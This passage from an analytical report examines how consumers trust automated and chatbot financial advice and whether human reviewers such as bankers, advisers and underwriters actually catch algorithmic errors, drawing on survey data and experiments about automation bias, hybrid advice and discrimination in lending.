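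In one part of the study, 31 people each tried two versions of the adviser, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious personality. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one). But their rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser, with an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious one. The researchers concluded that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice.

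The evidence is stronger for people's preference for the extrovert than for the difference in quality. With 31 people ranking four stocks each, a gap between 0.12 and 0.26 could easily be chance. The conscientious adviser was also instructed to be disagreeable and neurotic, which may be why people liked it less. Emotional trust, which the study measured by asking whether people felt content about relying on the adviser, was significantly higher for the extrovert only when both versions had correctly identified the investor's preferences. The change of manner made people about half a point keener to use an adviser, but there is no sign that it improved their decisions.

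A human name is a similar cue. A bank could rename its chatbot "Grace" without changing any of its answers or giving customers any information about the ninety-day penalty. The name might put customers more at ease, or it might lead them to expect human judgment and leave them disappointed when the chatbot repeats itself.

An adviser's style can also help customers. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) used conversations with language models to correct financial misconceptions of the kind that lead people to sell in a panic or avoid shares altogether. When the answers were too basic for participants' financial knowledge, participants found them less credible and the correction was substantially weaker. Adapting an explanation to the listener can therefore make people trust good advice they would otherwise dismiss, though a model could also use this skill to make bad advice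 persuasive.

### The firm's reputation

Few customers can check whether a portfolio suits them, so many rely on the firm's reputation. This is reasonable if bad conduct quickly becomes public and drives customers away. But the SEC announced its settlement with Schwab seven years after the misleading statements about cash began, and until then customers would have had little warning from Schwab's reputation. Betterment's customers were in a similar position while its software was failing to harvest their losses.

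Customers may also trust a chatbot because it carries their bank's name, even if another company trained the model. If Ruth trusts the chatbot in her bank's app, her trust may come from decades of holding a current account there. That trust is justified only to the extent that the bank has tested the model and will compensate her if it fails.

Many people are suspicious of firms' motives. The FCA found that 63% of UK adults were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them, and 67% that it would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. In focus groups for his review, Mills found that general scepticism about institutions and their incentives affected people's views of AI. Many participants nevertheless assumed that safeguards were already in place. Survey respondents most often said that clear protection if something went wrong (32%) and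 evidence of accuracy (30%) would make them more willing to use AI for their finances, while 24% said that nothing would.

These answers are relevant to the confidence argument for keeping a person in charge. Some respondents also wanted access to human support, and 59% were highly concerned about losing the chance to discuss their needs with a real person. But a firm could meet the two most common demands by offering a compensation scheme and publishing test results, without having an employee approve each recommendation.

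### Why the studies disagree

The experiments asked people to do different things and gave them different information.

| Study | What people had to do | What they knew about quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Choose a forecaster | They had seen the algorithm err | Aversion |
| Logg and colleagues, 2019 | Use advice in their own judgments | They had not seen it err | Appreciation |
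| Schaap and colleagues, investments | Choose who invests their money | The promised return | No general preference |
| Schaap and colleagues, dating | Choose who finds a match | The stated accuracy | Slight preference for the human |
| Antoniou | Judge whether answers were correct | The answer itself | No detectable preference |

Antoniou's formula helps explain this pattern. When researchers state the quality of both advisers, prior beliefs have less influence, so any aversion based on them should shrink. When researchers leave quality vague, participants have to guess, and those who expect less of algorithms will choose the human. Schaap and colleagues criticise some earlier studies for giving people little or unequal information, which favoured the human. Their own design may give people too much information, since real customers seldom see two advisers' expected results side by side.

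Trust also depends on the task. Antoniou cites research in which people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending jokes, than for measurable ones, such as buying stocks. Consumer finance includes tasks that seem measurable, such as picking a cheap index fund, and tasks that seem subjective, such as deciding how a widow should divide her pension between income and a gift to her children. The same customer might want an algorithm for the first and a person for the second.

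Finally, what people say does not reliably predict what they do. Schaap and colleagues cite Himmelstein and Budescu's finding that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. Antoniou cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors with money at stake cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm. Together, the recent studies provide little evidence that customers generally reject financial advice because it comes from a machine, but they do not establish how customers react after a machine has lost their money.

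### Advisers that no financial firm supervises

About a quarter of UK adults trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, although no financial firm backs them. Mills took that figure from the FCA's survey, which measured trust in the tools' competence by asking whether they provide reliable financial information or advice. Only 1% called them completely reliable, while 25% called them somewhat reliable and 36% thought them unreliable.

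Trust in the tools varies with age and prior use. Among people aged 25 to 34, 37% considered them reliable, compared with 12% of those over 75. The figure was 57% among people who had already used AI for their finances. Good experiences may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted the tools may have been more likely to try them.

People also trust chatbots for some things and not others. Of those who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and 71% to give useful guidance, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it does not know and 23% to avoid misleading information. This is a fairly sensible assessment of a language model, but it is less clear that people remember it when they read a fluent answer to their own question.

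Estimates of how many people use AI for financial questions vary widely. In the FCA survey, 16% of those who managed some part of their finances were using AI to help. *AI Financial Advice* reports that around half of respondents use language models for financial advice, both in its own survey and in industry surveys, and Kapadia and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 American consumers in which 51% used AI for financial advice or information. Part of the difference may be that the FCA asked about current use for specific tasks. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what an index fund is could answer no to that question but yes to a broader one.

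AI use in the UK was highest for debt advice, where mistakes can do the most damage. Nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year had used AI to help. Mills warns that false information can keep influencing people's decisions even after someone corrects it, so an adviser who tells a client that the chatbot was wrong may not undo the harm.

The survey also asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. The correct answer is that they can't formally complain or take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

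| Answer | All adults | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said that neither route exists | 40% | 39% |
| Wrongly chose one or both routes | 21% | 41% |
| Did not know | 39% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were no more likely to be right than other adults, but they were less likely to say they didn't know and about twice as likely to believe in a protection that doesn't exist. Some may have confused ChatGPT with the chatbot in their bank's app, where customers can complain.

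The survey found that about a fifth of UK adults use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Of these, 63% thought that AI gives reliable financial advice and 51% would probably use an autonomous service, compared with 27% and 21% of regular users who had less faith in its honesty. The trusting group was also about twice as likely to think it could complain (39% compared with 18%), so the people most willing to hand over decisions are more likely to be wrong about what happens if those decisions go badly.

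People's accounts of how they use the advice are more reassuring. Among those who had used AI when choosing a financial product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, said they had compared its advice with information from a provider or another source. Only 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, however, and a comparison protects people only if the other source covers the point the chatbot got wrong.

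### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

The inability to recognise bad advice would matter less if chatbots nearly always gave good advice. *AI Financial Advice*, the broadest recent test, from August 2026, compared the advice of general-purpose language models with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest as they age. Its recommendations include keeping savings for emergencies, owning a diversified mix of shares, and holding a smaller proportion of wealth in shares as one gets older. Following the models' advice would have moved most respondents closer to these recommendations. This is a benefit for someone who keeps everything in a current account and would otherwise get no advice.

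But agreement with broad principles is a fairly low standard, and *AI Financial Advice* also documents departures from the theory. It traces differences in the advice partly to how the models responded to otherwise identical questions and partly to what people wrote. Better models can fix only the differences that come from the models. If Ruth asks where to put £15,000 and forgets to mention the flat, a recommendation to buy a share fund may be wrong for her even if it is sound for most people her age, and she would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

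A chatbot may even strengthen a user's mistake. In three studies published in April 2026, Ross and colleagues found that language models could durably correct financial misconceptions when the researchers designed the conversation to do so. Models told only to discuss the misconception did no better than people reflecting alone, and conversations without any direction could entrench it. Most people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about money give it no such instructions. Someone who believes she should sell whenever the market falls may become more certain of it after a friendly discussion.

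Takayanagi and his colleagues tested most directly whether users notice the quality of advice. In the other part of their 2024 experiment, 29 people each tried an adviser that knew nothing about the investor and one that had a summary of the investor's preferences. The average correlation between participants' assessments of the stocks and the expert's ranking was 0.11 with the first adviser and 0.31 with the second. It rose to 0.48 where the second adviser had correctly recorded more than half of the preferences. Where it had not, the correlation was −0.23, meaning that people tended to favour stocks that suited the investor less well.

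Such failures were common for one type of investor, who liked risk and undervalued companies. On average, the model identified 70% of investors' preferences, and a human expert who held the same conversations identified 85%. For this type, the model identified only 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Sometimes participants confused technical terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks, and sometimes the model recorded preferences they had never expressed.

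Participants' ratings barely reflected these differences. Both advisers averaged 5.69 out of 7 for competence, and their scores for emotional trust were similar, at 5.10 and 5.24. Of seven ratings, only the one for providing financial knowledge was significantly higher for the personalised adviser. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users lack the skills to judge the advice, which leaves "no safety net if the LLM makes a mistake".

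That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Across all participants, the personalised adviser's better results were not statistically significant, so there may have been little for people to notice. The fairest comparison is among participants whose preferences the adviser had understood. For them, the improvement was significant, but ratings for competence and trust still hardly differed. However, this group was smaller than the 29 people the researchers had calculated they needed, so they could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The participants were also playing a role, and people investing their own savings might ask harder questions or be more eager to believe the answers.

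The results on the model's performance are out of date. Llama-3.1 8B was small even in 2024, and a current model would probably record an investor's preferences more accurately. The finding about users depends less on the model, and better models could make errors harder to notice because they would be rarer. The larger experiment by Kapadia and colleagues in 2026 did not test whether people can tell good advice from bad, because every version of the advice made the same recommendation. A proper test would give people good and bad recommendations from a current model, in the same confident style, and count how many of each they followed.

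## What a human adviser adds to automated advice

Many firms sell hybrid advice, which combines automated recommendations with access to a human adviser. The adviser may approve each recommendation or only be available by phone. The adviser might improve the advice, make customers more willing to follow it, or both. An experiment at a German savings bank measured the two effects separately.

### What the bankers changed

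Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering personal loans as a new investment for its customers. They used past loans from a platform where individuals lend to each other, so they already knew who had repaid. They trained a neural network on about a million of these loans, using seven facts about each, including the interest rate and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. The network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans held back from training.

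In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches took part in the study. Each judged ten loans out of a set of 24, rating the risk of each loan on a seven-point scale and recommending for or against investing. They then saw the model's risk rating and answered again. The researchers withheld the model's own recommendation so the bankers could not copy it. They also paid the bankers for accuracy.

After seeing the ratings, the bankers agreed with the model's recommendations 70% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than before. Departing from the model in the other 30% of cases did not improve the advice. Their final recommendations were 3 points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. However, with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything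 from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of 2.

The researchers chose ten of the 24 loans for the customers and used the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the model's rating. The model was right about seven of the ten, as were the bankers, and their recommendations differed on two.

| | Care worker's loan | Engineer's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €5,000 | €30,000 |
| Borrower's income | €25,000 | €97,200 |
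| Model's advice | Invest | Do not invest |
| Bankers' advice | Do not invest | Invest |
| Outcome | Repaid | Repaid |

The bankers corrected one of the model's three errors (a catch rate of 33%) and wrongly overrode one of its seven correct recommendations (a false override rate of 14%), so there was no net gain. This is unsurprising because they saw the same seven facts as the model and could not phone the borrowers to learn more.

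### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in the two branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. For each loan, a customer could keep €100 or invest it. A repaid loan returned the money with compound interest for the full term, and a default returned nothing. Customers made all ten decisions alone, then received advice and decided again. They knew that at least one in ten of them would be paid according to one randomly chosen decision.

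The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three descriptions of the adviser.

| Description | Customers | Advice they received |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | The model's |
| Banker with AI | 42 | The bankers', after seeing the model's rating |
| Banker alone | 43 | The same bankers' advice, with no mention of AI |

The model and the bankers had given identical recommendations and risk ratings on four of the ten loans. On these four, customers followed the advice 79% of the time if they thought it came from a banker with AI and 68% if they thought it came from AI alone. The difference is 15.5 percentage points in a regression that adjusts for customers' age, attitude to risk and initial choices. The regression includes all ten loans but gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so the comparison still comes almost entirely from these four.

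Customers who had not heard about the AI followed the bankers' advice about 5 percentage points more often than those who had, but this difference could be due to chance. So customers responded to the bankers, and it made little difference whether the bankers had used AI.

Both groups with a banker also read that her commission gave her no reason to mislead them, while the AI group read nothing about incentives. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore reflect that reassurance.

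### What the extra reliance was worth

Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by a banker with AI had payoffs 44.92% higher than those advised by AI alone. The figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives heavy weight to avoiding a total loss, so it does not mean that these customers earned 45% more euros. Keeping €100 instead of losing it raises that logarithm from 0 to about 4.6, while turning €100 into €200 adds only about 0.7.

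The gain also depends on which loans the researchers picked. The advice was right on all four loans that drive the comparison. Customers were advised to fund two borrowers, who both repaid, and to avoid two others, who both defaulted. Anyone who followed this advice more closely was bound to do better.

Across all ten loans, the advice was less valuable. Under the experiment's payment formula, always following the bankers would have earned a customer an average of about €111 a loan, and always following the model about €107. Funding every borrower regardless of the advice would have earned about €112, though with three total losses instead of one. Across the three groups, the average payoff fell from about €115 before the advice to €111 after it, but the results became less variable.

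Greater reliance on advice harms customers when the advice is wrong. Both the model and the bankers recommended lending to another care worker, who was borrowing €12,000 to pay off credit card debt and later defaulted. A customer who followed that advice only because it came from a banker would have lost her €100. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

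### Comfort or competence

Yang and colleagues explain the effect using the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the content and quality of a message. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as how they feel about its source. If customers had followed the banker with AI because they expected the pair to make better predictions, they should have relied less on the banker alone, but they did not.

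The theory also predicts that such cues matter more when people are uncertain. In line with this, the banker's involvement raised reliance by 21 points on loans the adviser rated high-risk, and by a statistically insignificant 9 points on the rest. But the high-risk result comes mainly from the two loans that everyone was told to avoid, so the difference may instead arise because customers take a banker's warning more seriously than her encouragement.

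A follow-up online experiment in the summer of 2024 removed several of these complications. Its 87 German-speaking participants saw the same ten loans, and all received the bankers' advice. Half read that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from a banker who had used one, with no promise about commission. Everyone learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Those told about a banker still relied on the advice more, this time by 7 points.

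Before they learned the true accuracy, participants guessed that a banker with AI would be right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for an AI alone and 65% for a banker alone. These guesses did not predict who followed the advice, which suggests that beliefs about its quality were not the main reason people followed it.

Participants also rated how comfortable and content they felt about relying on the adviser. Among those who were unsure of their initial decisions, this emotional trust accounted for about 4 points of extra reliance on the banker with AI. It had no detectable effect among more confident participants. The evidence supports the emotional explanation but does not settle it, because participants gave these ratings after making their decisions. Some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice.

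The field experiment used bank customers and real loans, but it covered only two branches, ten loans and a single visit of about seventeen minutes. People may also look for more reassurance, or examine advice more critically, when they invest their own savings instead of a researcher's €100. The model dates from 2021, before most customers had used a chatbot. The effect was smaller in 2024, perhaps because people had grown more used to AI or because the online participants were younger, but the difference between the two estimates could also be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a human's influence may matter less as AI becomes more accurate.

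### An adviser who leaves the portfolio alone

In the market, hybrid advice lasts for years, and the adviser may have no say over the investments. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied a large American service of this kind in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, using data from 2014 to 2018. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Greig works for Vanguard.

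The software chose each client's portfolio. A human adviser explained the plan, completed the enrolment, kept in touch and advised on related matters such as tax and debt. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service.

Every client had access to a person, so the researchers could only compare more successful advisers with less successful ones. The service matched clients to dedicated advisers based on who was free for an introductory call, so the assignment was close to random. For each client, the researchers rated the adviser by how many of the adviser's other clients had stayed, so that the client's own departure could not affect the rating. They then divided the advisers into two groups at the median.

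After three years, 90.6% of clients with the more successful advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of other clients. The advisers had virtually no influence on portfolios or returns, so better investment choices cannot explain the gap. The gap was wider among clients whose average return since joining was negative.

| Share of clients leaving each month | Average return positive | Average return negative |
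|---|---|---|
| Advisers who kept more clients | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Advisers who kept fewer clients | 0.44% | 0.62% |

Time with clients may be one reason. According to meeting logs, the more successful advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, and they scheduled the extra time themselves. When markets fell, however, clients of the less successful advisers had more contact. By then it was too late to reassure some of them. In exit surveys, clients leaving these advisers were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach. Clients leaving the more successful advisers more often cited costs and performance.

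Greig and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a client learns about the service from its returns. They estimate that a client with a more successful adviser starts out as confident as if she had already seen about 20 years of returns, compared with about 12 years for a client with a less successful adviser. One more year of returns therefore counts for 1/21 of the first client's revised expectation and 1/13 of the second's. If that year is 15 points worse than expected, the first client lowers her long-run expectation by about 0.7 points, while the second lowers hers by about 1.2 points and is more likely to leave.

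The model also includes a value for a client's satisfaction with being in the service, separate from what she earns. A more successful adviser adds as much satisfaction as an extra return of 0.3% a year, roughly the service's fee. When the researchers include the effect on confidence, they estimate that a client would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth to accept a less successful adviser.

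These estimates assume that clients stay because the service is worth more to them than leaving. An adviser who talked people into staying with a poor service would look just as valuable, because the model does not distinguish between informing clients and persuading them. The firm also benefits by about 0.26% of clients' assets when its more successful advisers keep people enrolled. Many clients may still have been right to stay, since advised investors earned higher average returns than self-directed ones, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

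The study cannot show how many people would leave if they had no human adviser. Its clients had chosen a service that required a call with a person, so they probably valued human contact more than most investors do.

Not letting the adviser choose the portfolio may also protect clients. In a survey experiment by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), professional advisers tended to recommend portfolios like their own, though older and more experienced advisers did so less.

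### When a person makes people hold back

A human adviser can also make people less willing to follow advice. *In Design and Humans we Trust*, by Breuer, Breuer and Renerken, describes experiments in which participants in Germany divided a hypothetical €50,000 between investments and then received a robo-adviser's recommendation. In one experiment, a professional adviser gave the recommendation by video call. Participants trusted the adviser more when a human was involved, but they followed the advice less.

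Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, a study of how people use expert algorithms, defines the term as a strong dislike of violations of trust norms. A loss after bad advice may hurt more if the customer feels that a person she trusted has let her down, so she may ignore the person's advice to avoid that risk.

This can explain how trust rises while reliance falls. Suppose good advice gains Ruth €10 and bad advice costs her €20. She should follow the advice if she thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If being let down by a person would feel like losing another €10, she should follow a human adviser only if she thinks that chance is above 75%. So if she believes the software is right 70% of the time and the human 73%, she would trust the human more but follow only the software.

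The explanation fits the results but remains an inference. In support, Breuer and colleagues report that the effect depended on how strongly participants disliked uncertainty. But people who dislike uncertainty may also react differently to a stranger on a video call for reasons unrelated to betrayal.

The savings bank's customers may have reacted differently because they only read about a banker and never dealt with her. They were also at their own bank and had read that her pay gave her no reason to mislead them, which directly addresses the fear of betrayal. If that assurance mattered, firms that want customers to accept good advice may gain more by removing commissions that reward bad advice than by adding a human adviser.

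Breuer and colleagues also found that people followed advice more when the software used bright colours, informal language and smiley faces. They followed it less when the software asked them 23 questions about themselves instead of one. Advice based on more answers should usually be more suitable, so whether people follow advice is a poor guide to its quality here too.

### Is it fair to advertise the human?

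Suppose Ruth's robo-adviser advertises "an expert behind every portfolio", and an employee looks at each portfolio but changes only one in a thousand. The advertisement may be literally true, and the employee, like Omar, may have good reason to agree with the software. But Ruth will probably conclude that the expert makes her portfolio better. Participants in the online experiment expected a banker to add 7 points to an AI's accuracy, whereas the savings bank's customers received advice that was right on seven loans out of ten with or without a banker.

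The firm could reply that reassurance is valuable in itself. If the expert's presence persuades Ruth to accept sound advice, or stops her from selling everything in a crash, she is better off even if the expert never changes a portfolio. Vanguard's advisers gave clients explanations and practical help while having almost no influence on their investments. Selling that service isn't misleading if the firm describes it accurately, for example by saying that software chooses the investments and an adviser explains them.

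The argument is much weaker for a firm that advertises human checks on its advice. Reassurance also makes customers follow bad advice, so a firm with a poor model could gain a lot from an adviser customers trust. A firm that claims an expert reviews every portfolio should be able to show that the expert has the time and information to find errors, and does find them.

In the online experiment, participants followed the banker more even after learning that the accuracy was 70% in both cases. This suggests that a firm can be frank about the adviser's limited role without losing customers' confidence, which makes vague advertising harder to excuse. But the presence of a human adviser may still make customers too trusting, even when the firm publishes accuracy figures.

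Firms can also mislead customers about the software's role. Yang and colleagues considered presenting the bankers' advice as if it came from AI alone, but decided that hiding the bankers' final say could be unethical. Yet they told the banker-only group nothing about the AI. The bankers did make the final recommendations, and professionals do not normally list every tool they use, so the omission is defensible when a banker has weighed the case herself. But if she merely signs what the software produces, calling it her advice misleads the customer about who made the decision.

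## Whether human reviewers notice the system's errors

A firm that advertises human checks on its decisions needs reviewers who remove more errors than they add. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 300 of them (3%) wrong. An underwriter reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the wrong decisions, or 180, but she also wrongly changes 4% of the 9,700 right ones, or 388. Although she catches most of the model's errors, her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 300 to 508.

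### When review reduces errors

As before, if every error does the same harm, review helps only when:

catch rate × error rate > false override rate × (1 − error rate)

For this underwriter, the left side is 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8%, so her false override rate must be below 0.018/0.97, or about 1.9%. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one, so a reviewer who rarely intervenes can do more good than one who catches most of the errors but also overrides a small share of the correct decisions.

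| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Changes few decisions | 20% | 0.3% | 60 | 29 | 269 |
| Changes many decisions | 60% | 4% | 180 | 388 | 508 |

The result can reverse if a missed error does more harm than a needless change. The busiest reviewer made 180 corrections and 388 mistakes, so she does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a needless change. The difference in harm could easily be that large for someone who checks a chatbot's answers. If the reviewer needlessly holds back a correct answer, Ruth waits an hour for it, but if the reviewer misses the early-withdrawal penalty, Ruth loses ninety days' interest.

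With loans, the ratio depends on whose losses count. A default on the earlier car loans cost the bank ten times what a good loan earned, so an underwriter who reverses refusals would have to be right more than ten times out of eleven for the bank to gain. A refused applicant who needs the car for work would accept a much lower success rate. Two people looking at the same review record can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the reviewer is worth keeping.

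### Overlooking errors, tolerating them and changing the wrong decisions

A reviewer may overlook an error. She may also notice it but let it stand, perhaps because an override needs her manager's signature, or because she assumes the model's output was based on information she doesn't have. Or she may intervene readily but override outputs that were correct, which raises her false override rate.

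A reviewer who catches few errors may have overlooked the rest, or she may have noticed them and let them pass. To find out which, a researcher has to ask what she thinks of each output before she decides what to do about it. Many experiments record only the final decision, so their results often fit more than one explanation. This matters to a bank because training a reviewer to spot errors achieves little if she already spots them but fears the consequences of reporting them.

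### Attention when errors are rare

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, is much older than modern AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that researchers have documented it well in aviation. They describe technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can interact, which makes the bias hard to combat. Some of these causes lie in the software's design, and others in the reviewer's motivation or her organisation. Yet the AI Act requires the developer, who does not control the reviewer's workload or what her employer rewards, to make reviewers aware of automation bias.

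Reviewers find it especially hard to stay attentive when errors are rare. If a model errs 3% of the time, an underwriter who reads 40 files a day will receive about six wrong decisions a week. If it errs once in a thousand decisions, she will receive one every five weeks. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that when a reviewer checks a system every day and finds nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out".

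As her attention declines, the reviewer can make fewer needless changes before she does more harm than good. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 3% to 0.5%, and her catch rate falls from 60% to 30% because she sees so few errors. The highest false override rate at which she still helps falls from about 1.9% to 0.15%, or 15 needless changes in 10,000 correct decisions. If she loses interest completely and approves everything, she no longer adds errors, but the bank is paying for a review that catches none.

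American Banker reports that Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%. These two risks may overlap. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, said that staff whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. The survey did not measure how many errors the banks' reviewers miss.

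In Catalonia's prisons, a tool called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff press one button to confirm its assessment or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites figures showing that staff agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. The paper suggests that the assessment acts as an anchor, because staff see it first and never have to record their own judgment.

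These two figures are less damning than they seem. Like Omar, staff may have good reason to agree so often, for example if the tool correctly rates most prisoners as low-risk. A high-risk rating can also be sensible even if most people who receive it never reoffend, just as a lender can reasonably refuse a group of applicants even if most of them would repay. But the figures do show that a bank could learn little from how often its staff agree with its system.

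### Students who could adjust a forecast

In an experiment, researchers can control what the system gets wrong. For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) recruited 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, with an average age of 24. Each participant predicted the percentiles of 20 American high school students in a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and region.

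Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked human estimates almost identical to the model's. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their prediction. The other 184 were in the loop and could submit the estimate or change it as much as they liked. A prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth could earn them 15 Swiss francs.

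Being able to adjust the model's estimate made people more likely to choose the model over the human, by 7 percentage points from 66% when they had to accept the estimate. They were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4 (p = 0.04).

Participants in the loop changed 63% of the estimates, even though the screen filled in each one and they could have submitted it unchanged. But they changed the wrong ones, or changed them in the wrong direction.

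The reviewers did no better with large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as the worst quarter of estimates, those off by at least 26 percentiles.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that participants changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". This weakens a common argument for human review, that reviewers will prevent disasters even though they may do little for ordinary decisions.

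The defence survives in some settings, however, because the experiment tested only one kind of large error. The model was badly wrong about students whose scores were far from what their profiles suggested. Participants saw the same profiles as the model, so they had little chance of recognising those students. An underwriter could learn about Ruth's stay in hospital from a phone call, but participants had no similar source of information. The experiment also did not test large errors that are visible on the page, such as an income with an extra zero.

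The study also found some evidence of automation bias. Participants were as likely to change the model's estimates as a person's, but when they made a change, they moved the model's estimates by about 0.9 percentiles less. This effect is small, as is the overall loss of accuracy, at about 3% of the average error. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might intervene better than students, but suggest they might also do worse because they tend to take less notice of advice.

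Researchers have run experiments of this kind on lending before. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, lists two papers from 2019 by Yiling Chen and Ben Green. Green later criticised governments' oversight policies. The two researchers studied tasks that included predicting loan defaults with an algorithm's help. They called the arrangement "algorithm in the loop", which treats the person as the decision-maker and the software as the addition. Their work predates today's language models, but researchers still ask whether a person and an algorithm together decide better than the algorithm alone.

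### Bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals review more skilfully than students. Its experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, including 705 from banking.

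The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had already played a game about trust. Each received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 tokens, and could send back any amount, including nothing. The researchers used the results to train two models to predict who would send back the most. The model they called generic used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the one they called fair used neither.

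Each banker then chose one borrower to lend to from each of 12 pairs. The banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen borrowers had sent back. Some bankers worked alone, some had the fair model's recommendations and some had the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic, so a banker could see that a man got two pluses and a woman two minuses.

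| Bankers' help | Average repayment from borrowers they chose | Average repayment from borrowers the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | No recommendation |
| Fair model | 107 | 115 |
| Generic model | 110 | 120 |

Bankers working alone chose borrowers no better than chance, and the models' advice did not improve their results. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". If people override a model almost half the time whether it is right or wrong, they catch nearly half of its errors, which looks respectable, but they also reject nearly half of its correct recommendations.

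The study probably exaggerates the models' advantage. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of borrowers, which they acknowledge may overstate how well the models would perform on new people. The bankers could also use little of their professional knowledge, because a game involving €4.30 has no payslips or bank statements, and repayment depends on what borrowers are willing to pay rather than what they can afford.

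The reviewers did little to prevent discrimination, which was the researchers' main concern. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They ignored most of the generic model's advice, but it still moved their choices towards Germans and away from Italians. The two published accounts differ on gender. Without AI, participants as a whole had somewhat favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper, reports that the generic model turned this into discrimination against women. The full report finds such a reversal among male participants, but describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men. These results combine bankers with human resources staff, and bankers who worked alone had not discriminated noticeably by gender or nationality.

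The researchers had told participants what was wrong with the generic model, yet participants rated it just as fair as the other one. Some may have overlooked the warning. Others may have understood it and followed the model anyway, because its recommendations paid better and the game rewarded repayment.

Follow-up interviews support the idea that people sometimes notice a problem and do nothing. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. Thirteen volunteers are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but it would explain why a reviewer might let a profitable but discriminatory recommendation stand.

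The fair model did not solve the problem either, because people overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. German participants, for example, still favoured German applicants when they used it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute their results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Neither these professionals nor the students in Switzerland improved the model's advice by changing it. The students preferred the model but made its estimates worse, while the professionals mostly disregarded it.

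How much participants said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it. A bank may therefore learn little by asking its underwriters whether they think for themselves, even if they answer sincerely.

### What explanations do for a reviewer

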